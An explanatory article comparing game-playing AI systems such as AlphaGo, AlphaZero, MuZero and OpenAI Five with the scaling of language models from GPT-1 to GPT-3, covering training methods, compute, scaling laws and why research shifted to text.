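# Scaling language models as an alternative to game-playing AI research

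## What are the two approaches, and what does each of them scale?

Researchers who scale language models train a single program to continue text, and improve it mainly by giving it more text, internal capacity and computing power. This became the dominant approach to artificial intelligence (AI) in the early 2020s. In the 2010s, many of the field's most famous results came from teams that each built a system to master one game, such as Go, chess, StarCraft or Dota 2.

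AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, belongs to that older line of research. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that it reached a superhuman level in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) within 24 hours of starting from random play. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, so the copy that plays Go cannot play chess. Nor can it explain a move in English.

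OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict what comes next in a text, rather than to win a game (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*). The same model could translate, answer trivia questions, unscramble words and do three-digit arithmetic when a user described the task or showed it a few examples. It was weak at some tasks, such as judging whether one statement follows from another. Its successors write software, and by September 2026 there were models that could operate computers and carry out research projects, according to *An Alien Mind* (2026) by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

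AlphaZero is a task-specific system, trained for one task with a reward and a simulator made for that task. GPT-3 is a language model, a program trained to predict the next piece of text. The meaning of "language model" has broadened over time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for large models that also process computer code, images and commands to other software.

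### Networks, parameters and training

Both kinds of program are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. A network takes in numbers that represent the positions of stones on a board, or the words so far in a text, then multiplies and adds them in layer after layer to produce other numbers. The adjustable multipliers are called parameters, and researchers usually measure a network's size by its number of parameters, N. GPT-3 has 175 billion. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, had about 159 million, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021).

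Training sets the network's parameters, which start at random values. The network produces an output, and a formula computes the loss, a score for how far that output is from a target. The training program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. It repeats this process a very large number of times. Go programs and language models are both trained this way, but their targets come from different sources.

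### Learning from a game

Game systems get their targets from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error that makes rewarded actions more likely. In self-play, a form of reinforcement learning, the system plays against copies of itself, so it always has an opponent of its own strength and needs no record of human games. AlphaZero combined self-play with tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing a move.

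Its training ran in a loop. Given a position, the network produced two things: a probability for each possible move (**p**), and a forecast of the result (v). Before every move the program simulated 800 continuations, favouring moves that the network rated highly and that the search had not yet tried much. How often the search visited each move gave a second, better-considered set of probabilities (**π**). The program played both sides to the end and scored the game z: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Training then reduced this loss:

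l = (z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + a small penalty on large parameters

The first term grows when the network predicts the wrong winner. The second grows when the moves it selects without search differ from those selected by the search. Improving the network makes the next search stronger, which provides better training targets. For Go, this loop ran through 21 million games in 34 hours.

People still had to do a good deal of work for each game. Silver and colleagues gave the program the exact rules, so that it could simulate moves and tell when a game was over. They also encoded each board as a stack of grids, with 17 for Go, 119 for chess and 362 for shogi. Chess needed its own scheme for representing 4,672 possible moves. The learning procedure carried over almost unchanged, with only the amount of random exploration adjusted to the number of legal moves, but each trained network could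 play only one game. Dota 2 took even more manual work, because the OpenAI team also used its knowledge of the game to choose intermediate rewards, such as rewards for collecting resources.

### Learning from text

A language model is trained on text split into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and D stands for the number of tokens in training. The network reads a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example "I really like chocolate", in which the network reads "I really like" and is scored on the probability it gave to "chocolate". Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answer.

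The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the true next words. Suppose those probabilities were 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1 in three contexts. Their negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30, so the loss is 1.46. A model that gave every true word a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. A confident wrong guess raises the loss sharply. If the third probability had been 0.001, its negative logarithm would have been 6.91 and the loss 3.00. A loss of 1.46 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.3 equally likely words, since e to the power 1.46 is 4.3.

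With logarithms to base 2, the same three predictions average 2.1 bits. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, shows that this is how many bits per token a computer would need to store the text without loss if it used the model's predictions to encode it. A model that predicts the text better therefore compresses it better, and Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats "compressor" and "predictor" as the same thing. Pachocki holds that modern AI mostly harnesses one predictor trained on a very large body of data, though from afar it may look like a collection of techniques for separate skills.

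Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that losses vary with the data set and with how a developer splits text into tokens. A model with longer tokens makes fewer and harder predictions over the same page, so its average loss per token is higher even if it predicts the page equally well. A fall in loss within one family of models, on the same test text, therefore means more than a gap between two companies' figures, which may mean very little.

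Jason Wei, then a researcher at OpenAI, uses examples to explain how learning to predict the next word can produce a translator. His lecture slides, *Scaling paradigms for large language models*, list sentences whose next word depends on a particular skill. Completing "3 + 8 + 4 =" in an answer key takes arithmetic, and completing "The capital of Azerbaijan is" takes knowledge of a fact. In another example, Zuko stands next to Iroh, who is in the kitchen making tea, and to finish "Zuko left the", the model has to work out where Zuko was. A large body of text contains millions of such examples, mixed together, so training a model to lower its loss on that text trains all these skills at once.

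Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) describes how a language model learns easy patterns before hard ones, with its prediction error measured in bits per character. Random guessing gives an error of 8 bits. Knowing how common each letter is lowers that to about 5, and knowing which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, whole sentences begin to make sense. Later gains look tiny. For example, a model that always picks the right pronoun for "Janelle" beats one that guesses between "he" and "she" by less than 0.02 bits per character, yet every reader would notice the difference. According to the essay, the last small reductions are the ones that require reasoning.

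That argument describes what an ideal predictor would need, but an ideal predictor might be unattainable. Branwen had long doubted the argument because the necessary text might not exist, or networks might use their capacity on surface detail. The evidence from GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind.

Researchers call this first, general stage of training pretraining, and it produces a base model. A base model continues text, and a prompt can steer it without further training. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one worked example in the prompt and 71.2% with several. Its parameters stayed fixed throughout, and this use of the prompt is called in-context learning. Current products go through further stages, including reinforcement learning, before release. According to Raschka, pretraining roughly supplies the knowledge, later training gives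 the model access to it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it.

| | Task-specific game system | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the training signal | The result of each game, sometimes with hand-chosen rewards along the way | The token that really came next in existing text |
| What people must build for a new task | A simulator, an encoding of positions and moves, a reward, and a new training run | Often only a prompt; further training for harder work |
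| What grows when more compute goes in | Games played, size of the network, depth of look-ahead | Parameters and tokens of text |
| What the result can do | Play its game, often better than any person | Many tasks that fit into text, at uneven quality |

The "only a prompt" entry slightly understates the human work that goes into language models. Developers also choose the training text, though that work serves all tasks at once. Raschka expects some future gains to come from mundane decisions about this text, such as how much computer code to include.

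### Both approaches used enormous compute

The compute figures for the two approaches don't fit a contrast between small, clever systems and large, crude ones. Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Large totals are often given in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

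Training a language model takes about 6 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOP), where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Each token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and Brown and colleagues multiply by three to include the work of adjusting the parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

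AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from which DeepMind developed AlphaZero, used 1,860 petaflop/s-days of training compute, according to an estimate cited in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. That is about half as much as GPT-3 used almost three years later. A calculation posted under *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* puts AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly 2,300 petaflop/s-days, but it assumes a rate of hardware use, so the figure is only a rough guide. OpenAI Five used 770 petaflop/s-days, give or take 50. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* found in 2018 that training compute had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero. It also counts interactive environments as a kind of data, which fairly describes what a game simulator provides.

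However, the two approaches use compute differently. OpenAI Five had less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters but used about a fifth as much compute, because its fairly small network played Dota 2 throughout 180 days of training. AlphaZero similarly used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games and 64 chips of a newer type to adjust its parameters. A self-play system has to generate its own experience, whereas a language model uses its training compute to learn from experience that people have already written down.

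Game researchers also believed in scale. Berner and colleagues say that scaling up existing reinforcement learning methods was key to their success. Wei defines scaling as moving along a continuous axis, usually compute, data or model size, and expecting sustained improvement. AlphaZero fits that definition well because its chess rating rose with training and, after four hours, passed that of Stockfish, a champion chess program.

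Spending more on a chess program improved its chess rating. When the same kind of spending lowers a language model's loss, the improvement is an average over grammar, arithmetic, geography, programming and whatever else the text contains, though these do not necessarily improve equally. Wei concludes that even extreme investment can be justified if the measure of capability is very general. The case for investment runs out much sooner for a Go program that already beats every professional, because more practice only improves its Go.

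## How did game-playing systems become superhuman, and why did their skill stay in the game?

Computers took longer to master Go than chess. Chess programs look several moves ahead and then score the position with a formula that people wrote and tuned. A Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, against about 35 in chess, and many researchers thought it impossible to write a usable formula for judging Go positions. AlphaGo, DeepMind's predecessor to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, used neural networks to narrow down the moves and judge the positions.

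### How AlphaGo chose a move

Silver, Huang and colleagues built the program in stages, as they describe in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016). They first trained a policy network, which gives every legal move in a position a probability, to imitate human experts using 30 million positions from an online Go server. On positions it had not seen, its first choice matched the expert's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best result from other groups. They then copied the network and improved the copy by reinforcement learning. The copy played against its earlier versions, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, until it beat the original network in more than 80% of games.

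The team next trained a value network to predict the winner from a given position. Their first attempt used whole human games and failed. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone but share the same result, so the network memorised the games. The team then generated new games by self-play and took only one position from each, again 30 million in all. The resulting network was nearly as accurate as playing a position out many times with the stronger policy network, and needed 15,000 times less computation.

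During a match, tree search combined the networks. Each simulation started from the current position and followed a path of moves and replies, taking at every step the move with the highest total of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through the move, P is the probability from the policy network, and N is the number of times the search has tried the move. Suppose two moves have the same Q. One has a P of 0.4 and nine visits, so its bonus is proportional to 0.04. The other has a P of 0.1 and no visits, so its bonus is proportional to 0.1, and the search tries it next. The search therefore starts with the moves to which the network gives the highest probabilities, but tries others as the visits to those moves add up.

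When a simulation reached a new position, the program scored it by averaging the value network's forecast with the result of one rollout, a very fast game played to the end. It then updated Q for every move on the path. When time ran out, it played the move it had visited most. The search worked better with the policy network trained to imitate people than with the stronger self-trained one, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

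In October 2015 AlphaGo, running on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips (GPUs), beat the European champion Fan Hui five games to nil. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

### What the later programs did without

AlphaGo searched only when choosing a move in a match. AlphaGo Zero also searched during training, which made human games unnecessary. A search guided by a network usually finds better moves than the network does alone, so in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the network to reproduce the search's results. AlphaZero later used the same training loop.

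Search made AlphaGo Zero much stronger. Its final network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it simply played its most probable move, and 5,185 when it used search. A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent wins about 75% of their games.

AlphaGo Zero also dropped the hand-made descriptions of Go positions and the rollouts, and it used one network to suggest moves and evaluate positions instead of a separate network for each. It started from random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. The team also trained the same kind of network on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program played better than it within 24 hours of training.

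David Silver, the lead author, concluded from this result that "algorithms matter much more" than data and computation, as he told the news agency AFP, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*. His conclusion fits the match, in which AlphaGo Zero used four of Google's specialised chips and its opponent used 48. It is less convincing for training, because training AlphaGo Zero took about half as much compute as training GPT-3.

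AlphaZero removed the parts of AlphaGo Zero that were specific to Go. Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change what a position means, so AlphaGo Zero had turned each position into eight training examples. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns move only forwards, so AlphaZero did not use the extra examples. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), the final version of the AlphaZero paper, reports that AlphaZero still won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero. Of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, while examining 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. The Go training for this version took 13 days, compared with 34 hours in the 2017 preprint.

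AlphaZero's search still relied on being given the exact rules. MuZero, DeepMind's next program, learned a substitute. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, divided it into three functions:

- s⁰ = h(observations) turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, the hidden state.
- rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ) takes a hidden state and an imagined move a, and predicts the immediate reward r and the next hidden state.
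- **p**ᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ) gives move probabilities and a forecast of the result, as AlphaZero's network did.

The search runs entirely on these hidden states. Training requires only that the rewards, moves and results predicted from them, up to five steps ahead, match what happened in play, so the states need not resemble a real board. MuZero equalled AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and set a new record for average performance across 57 Atari video games.

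The learned model had limits. In Go, MuZero kept improving when given far more time to search than it had in training. In the Atari games, the benefit of longer search levelled off at about 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate there. MuZero still had to practise on the real games. For its best Atari results, it used 20 billion frames of each game, more than ten years of continuous play at normal speed.

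### StarCraft and Dota 2

Unlike board games, where both players see everything and take turns, StarCraft II and Dota 2 hide most of the map, run in real time and involve thousands of decisions per game. Researchers hoped these games would be a step towards messier problems outside games.

AlphaStar beat two professionals in January 2019, as KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) reports. DeepMind then made the contest fairer. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the October version played the full game without restrictions and saw the map through a camera view, as a person does.

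A strategy in StarCraft can beat one opponent and lose to another that is no stronger overall, as in rock-paper-scissors. A system that only ever plays its latest self may therefore cycle through strategies without getting stronger overall. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues instead trained AlphaStar in a league of agents that kept adapting to each other's strategies. Berner and colleagues, comparing AlphaStar with their own project, explain that it also used statistics from human replays to guide choices such as the order in which it put up buildings. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three of the game's races and ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked players, though this does not establish that it could beat the very best.

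OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a game between two teams of five characters called heroes, without tree search or human games. Five copies of one network controlled the five heroes, and they played 80% of their training games against the current version and 20% against older ones. Training ran from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. Berner and colleagues fed the system about two million frames of play every two seconds, and at the peak they used up to 1,536 GPUs just to adjust the parameters. By the final match, the system had played about 45,000 years of Dota, or 250 years a day, according to OpenAI's account of the event.

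OpenAI Five lost to professionals in August 2018. The main change after that was eight times as much training compute, and the new version beat the old one in 99.9% of games. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. Alex Irpan, who blogs about machine learning, pointed out that one ranking put OG 11th at the time, but he did not think this mattered much because OpenAI Five had also beaten three other professional teams in private.

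The restrictions on OpenAI Five's matches matter more. Dota 2 had 117 heroes, and the system could play with or against only 17 of them. The matches left out items that let a player control several units at once, and hand-written scripts decided which items to buy. Irpan calculated that 17 heroes allow only about 9.8 million possible pairs of teams, so a computer can choose its heroes by checking them all. It could not do this with all 117. OpenAI spent several weeks training the system with up to 25 heroes. It reached about the 95th percentile of players with the new ones, but was not improving fast enough to be ready for the final.

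OpenAI then opened the system to the public for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. The wins include 3,140 games that opponents abandoned, but without those games the win rate is still 99%. Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games.

### What these successes depended on

All of these systems learned in a fast, exact simulation of the task. AlphaGo Zero averaged about 19 complete games a second over its three-day run. Dota was far slower to simulate, taking milliseconds for each step, while a chess or Go program can update its board in nanoseconds. OpenAI (2018) was already using 128,000 processor cores when its system was only starting to beat amateur teams. Most work has no exact simulation. Nobody can write a program that predicts exactly how a patient will respond to a drug or a customer to an email. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave this as the reason planning programs had not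 spread to robotics, industrial control or digital assistants. A rough simulation is sometimes enough, however. OpenAI used its Dota training software to teach a robotic hand to turn a block, entirely in simulation, and the skill carried over to a physical hand.

The games also had a score that nobody could dispute, though learning can be slow when a system is rewarded only for the final result. OpenAI's earlier one-against-one Dota system learned about ten times more slowly that way than with extra rewards for things like kills. The Dota team could check those extra rewards against the real objective, which was winning. With a legal brief or a research plan, however, experts may disagree about whether it is good, and the outcome that would settle the matter may be years away.

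Game-playing systems could practice without limit, and their mistakes harmed no one. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in training, according to Silver and colleagues' preprint. After the Dota final, OpenAI acknowledged that its methods needed amounts of experience that "can be impractical outside of a game or simulated environment". People need much less. In an interview after the match, which Irpan quotes, the OG player N0tail said that the team would surely win one game out of five against OpenAI Five, and would win very reliably if it could play 50. The prediction was never tested in a long series, but it describes an ability to adapt within a few games that OpenAI Five lacked, because its parameters stayed fixed during a match.

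The method also took a lot of engineering. OpenAI had expected Dota to require new kinds of algorithm and found that scale was enough, but reaching that scale took most of the research effort. Berner and colleagues measured part of this effort by training a second system from scratch after the match, using the finished code and settings. It took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of the original compute, and beat the champion version in more than 98% of games. Much of the remaining compute had gone into training while the team was still working out what to build. Building a system for bookkeeping or insurance claims this way would mean repeating that process, starting with a simulator of the work. By 2020, laboratories saw a possible cheaper alternative.

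### How far the skill carried

Only testing a trained system on something else can show how narrow it is. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, confirms that skill at one board game does not carry over to another.

Within a single game, the evidence on whether skill carried over is more mixed. Dota's publisher changed the rules about every two weeks, and each change could make part of what OpenAI Five had learned obsolete. The team developed a procedure it called surgery, which transferred the old parameters into a network that fitted the new version of the game, and then continued training. It did this more than twenty times. One update arrived eight days before the match against OG. Surgery spared the system from starting again at random play, but it still needed more training after a rule change, and sometimes the team cut back what the system played, as when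 it removed a hero called Lich after an update altered his abilities. OpenAI Five could, however, play alongside human teammates, although it had trained only with copies of itself. OpenAI had assumed that this would need separate training.

The most surprising evidence comes from Go itself, with no change to the rules. KataGo is a free Go program that learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero did, and is far stronger than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other networks solely to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). Each attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network in its own search to predict KataGo's replies.

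Their first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo. KataGo would pass too early, the attacker would pass as well, and the computer rules then scored the unfinished board in the attacker's favour. To close this loophole, the researchers forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer affect the result, and then trained a new attacker.

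The new attacker exploits a real weakness in KataGo's play. It leads KataGo to form a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures the group, which KataGo fails to defend. The attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players, and still won 72% at 10 million simulations per move. Yet the attacker is bad at Go, and amateurs beat it easily.

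Finding this attack took up to 14% as much compute as training KataGo, as well as free access to KataGo's network. Using it is much easier. Human experts learned it and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. More search protected KataGo only partly, and the central weakness remained even when its training included games against the attack.

KataGo had played an enormous number of games, all against versions of itself. Self-play removes the weaknesses that a copy of the system is likely to find. In theory, an idealised form of self-play ends in a strategy that nobody can exploit, but these results show that a real system can become superhuman long before it reaches that point. "Superhuman" here describes average strength against opponents who are trying to play good Go.

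### The reply that the method was general

Game researchers could answer the charge of narrowness by saying that they were developing a method, and that each trained network was only one product of it. The record supports them. AlphaZero used one algorithm for three board games, and MuZero's algorithm worked on those three and 57 video games. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) already suggested applications in protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) traces a line from AlphaGo to several later systems, including AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems.

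But a general method of this kind still has to be applied separately to each problem. Berner and colleagues expected their approach to solve any continuous contest between two teams in which one side's gain is the other's loss, provided that hundreds of thousands of copies of it can be simulated in parallel. Many games meet these conditions, but very few jobs do. Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, calls its scientific models "highly specialized" and argues that the largest scientific problems need general systems that can connect different subjects. In 2018 OpenAI expressed the hope that a system able to master a complex video game would be highly general, but OpenAI Five was not.

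### Scaling laws within a game

Within a single game, performance improved predictably with more compute. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, showed this with Hex, in which two players place pieces on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones chose Hex because its rules stay the same when the board grows. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and had them play one another in about 700 million games. Training took only about 500 hours on consumer graphics cards.

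Below a certain amount of compute, training achieved nothing better than random play. Above it, the best rating that a given amount of compute C could buy on a board of width b followed a straight line:

Elo ≈ 510 · log₁₀ C − 430 · b − 4,400

Jones set the rating scale so that perfect play scores zero and anything weaker scores below zero. Ten times more compute raises a player's rating by about 500 points, so a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two games in three. Adding one row and one column to the board lowers the rating by 430 points, and making up that loss takes about seven times the compute (10 to the power 430/510).

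Jones had wondered whether the ratings would jump if a network suddenly learned a key idea. They never did, though Jones cautions that this could be peculiar to Hex, which has simple rules. When Jones fitted the formula only to small boards, it also predicted the results on larger boards well, and the error shrank quickly with each board size added. A researcher could therefore use experiments that need little computation to predict the result of one that needs much more.

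Jones also found that training compute can replace search compute. On the 9×9 board, a player trained with ten times more compute needed about one-fifteenth as much search per move to reach the same rating. This surprised Jones, because search uses so much less compute than training. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them. Longer training makes sense for a developer who expects to play millions of games, while one who needs only a few excellent moves can search longer instead.

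Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar regularities in Connect Four and Pentago, and calculated the best network size for a given amount of compute. If their formula also held for Go and chess, AlphaZero could have become stronger in the same training time with networks up to 100 times larger. They warn that it may not hold, since those games are far more complex. Larger networks also take longer to choose each move, which is a disadvantage in timed games.

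Such a curve has to end at perfect play, because extra compute cannot raise the rating any further. In Hex, by Jones's formula, a program reaches perfect play on the 9×9 board at about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which one graphics card can supply in a few hours.

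## Why did researchers turn from games to larger language models?

OpenAI first tried to move beyond narrow skill by collecting many more games. In December 2016 it released Universe, software that let a program use a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. The launch announcement, *Universe* (2016), gave AlphaGo as an example of narrow skill, since nobody could explain the rules of another board game to it and then play a match. Researchers started each new system from scratch and let it act at random through tens of millions of trials. OpenAI wanted to train a single system on so many games, websites and applications that it could apply what it had learned to unfamiliar ones.

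Rewards were an obstacle because only 100 of the 1,000 simple browser games in the release had one. Each game stored its score differently, so OpenAI had to train a separate network to read scores off the screen. Web tasks, such as finding a flight, were even harder. If a booking takes ten correct actions in a row, and a random action is correct one time in a hundred, an untrained program would complete one booking in 10²⁰ attempts. Until then, it would get no feedback about which clicks had helped.

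Andrej Karpathy, who worked on Universe's web tasks, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that the work failed because the reward was "too sparse" and the network had no prior understanding of what was on the screen (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). OpenAI had seen a hint of this in 2016, when some web tasks that reinforcement learning had failed to solve became solvable after the network first learned to imitate recordings of people.

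Few people at the time expected the missing understanding to come from text. Clark (2016), who worked at OpenAI and had helped to launch Universe, predicted in *Issue 19* of the newsletter Import AI that environments and computation would matter more than static datasets. He was right about computation, but OpenAI's next important result came from a static dataset of shopping reviews.

### From product reviews to GPT-3

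Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, which took about a month on four graphics chips. The network summarised what it had read in 4,096 numbers. One of them closely tracked whether a review was favourable, although the researchers had not given the network that information. That number alone classified 92.30% of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 together. When the researchers fixed this one number at a positive value, the network wrote mostly praise, and at a negative value it wrote complaints.

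This "sentiment neuron" suggested that prediction could produce useful skills as a by-product. With 11 labelled examples, the model matched an earlier system that had needed 6,920, according to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017). But the skill did not extend far beyond product and film reviews. On reviews of local businesses, 10,000 times more labelled examples raised accuracy by little more than one percentage point. The model also did badly at judging how closely two descriptions of pictures or videos were related. Radford and colleagues put much of this down to the training text. A network trained only on product reviews was narrow in much the same way as one trained only on Go, so breadth required varied text as well as prediction.

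OpenAI broadened the approach in June 2018 with GPT-1, which trained on a few thousand books. GPT-1 was a transformer, a type of network that Google researchers had introduced a year earlier, in which each word can draw directly on any earlier word in the passage. After pretraining, OpenAI fine-tuned the model by training it a little further on labelled examples of each task. OpenAI reported that, with almost no other changes, GPT-1 beat the previous best result on 12 of 15 measures. Even without fine-tuning, the model could classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative with about 80% accuracy. To test this, the team added the word "very" after each sentence and checked whether the model rated "positive" or "negative" more likely to come next.

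Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, tested how well a language model could perform tasks without fine-tuning. Their model, GPT-2, was trained on 8 million web pages. On a reading comprehension test, it matched or beat three of four systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples. It did poorly on other tasks. Its summaries of news articles scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random, and it answered only 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly. But the smallest of the four models they trained answered less than 1%, which suggested that size was part of the problem. GPT-3, its successor, was more than 100 times larger than GPT-2.

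| | GPT-1 | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | June 2018 | February 2019 | May 2020 |
| Parameters | 117 million | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Training text | About 5 GB of books | 40 GB of web pages | 300 billion tokens from web pages, books and Wikipedia |
| Usual way to set it a task | Fine-tuning | A prompt, with weak results on most tasks | A prompt, often with worked examples |

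OpenAI gave up games after succeeding at them. It released GPT-2 two months before OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions, and it retired the Dota system from competition after that victory.

### The argument for text

The case for training on text instead of games has four premises. Text records very many tasks, and a model has to master them, at least in part, to predict the text well. The text already exists, so researchers don't have to build a simulator or design a reward. Once trained, one model can serve many purposes.

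Radford and colleagues had examples from their own data to support the claim that text records many tasks. One web page quotes the French sentence "Je ne suis pas un imbecile" and translates it in brackets as "I'm not a fool". The team had tried to remove foreign-language pages, and only about 10 megabytes of French remained, some 500 times less than earlier studies of translation without paired examples had used. GPT-2 still learned to translate French into English, scoring 11.5 on BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. The best system that had also learned without paired examples scored 33.5. Researchers could not match the variety of tasks found in text by writing out tasks by hand. The two most ambitious attempts had combined 10 and 17 datasets, and the GPT-2 team thought a general system might need hundreds or thousands.

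However, text leaves a lot out, since people seldom write down what everyone already knows. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 had difficulty with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge, and pointed out that such models have no experience of video or of handling physical objects. This missing knowledge is a serious problem for plumbing but a much smaller one for programming, where the work consists of text.

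The claim that prediction requires mastery has a mathematical basis. Write a translation exercise as one sequence of tokens s₁ to sₙ, with the instruction first, then the English sentence, then the French one. The probability a model gives to the whole sequence is

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Taking negative logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the loss on the sequence is the loss on the instruction and the English plus the loss on the French. Ordinary translation training reduces only the loss on the French. A model with the lowest achievable loss on every token also has the lowest achievable loss on the French, so an ideal predictor of text is also the best translator that the data allow.

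Real models predict text imperfectly. In preliminary experiments, Radford and colleagues found that models learned tasks much more slowly by predicting text than through direct training. The loss also gives every token equal weight, as Brown and colleagues note, so a model can lower it by getting better at predicting unimportant tokens. GPT-2 often relied on shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with any name from the document.

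Branwen replies in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that shortcuts stop working as the data grow. A network could probably memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need to represent a method of addition. It can't memorise every sum on the internet, so with enough text and capacity, learning to add becomes the simpler way to predict them. This explains how prediction can teach a network a real skill, but only one that the text exercises often enough.

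Text provides a training target with every token, while nine out of ten browser games in Universe had no reward. People still have to choose the text, because much of the raw web is unintelligible. The GPT-2 team used only pages linked from Reddit posts that had earned at least three points from users' votes. For GPT-3, the researchers trained a classifier to prefer pages that resembled these, and cut 45 terabytes of compressed web text to 570 gigabytes.

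A more serious difficulty is that training on text teaches a model to imitate what people have written but doesn't reward it for doing better. In Go, programs that learned by playing against themselves had already surpassed those that learned by imitating people. Brown and colleagues also expected training on prediction alone to reach its limits. They suggested adding reinforcement learning or having models learn their goals from people, and laboratories later did both.

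In 2020, a specialist model was often still a better choice than one general model. Fine-tuned models beat GPT-3 on many tests, and GPT-3 was expensive to run because it had a wide range of skills, most of which any one user did not need. But fine-tuning typically required thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task. Nobody had collected such a dataset for most of the things people might want a computer to do with text, so no specialist models existed for those tasks.

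### The Bitter Lesson and the scaling hypothesis

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, published the best-known general argument for scale, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a month after GPT-2 appeared. He concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Building in expert knowledge often helps over the length of a typical project, when a researcher has a fixed amount of computation. Over a slightly longer period, much more computation becomes available, and the hand-built knowledge makes it harder to use. Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

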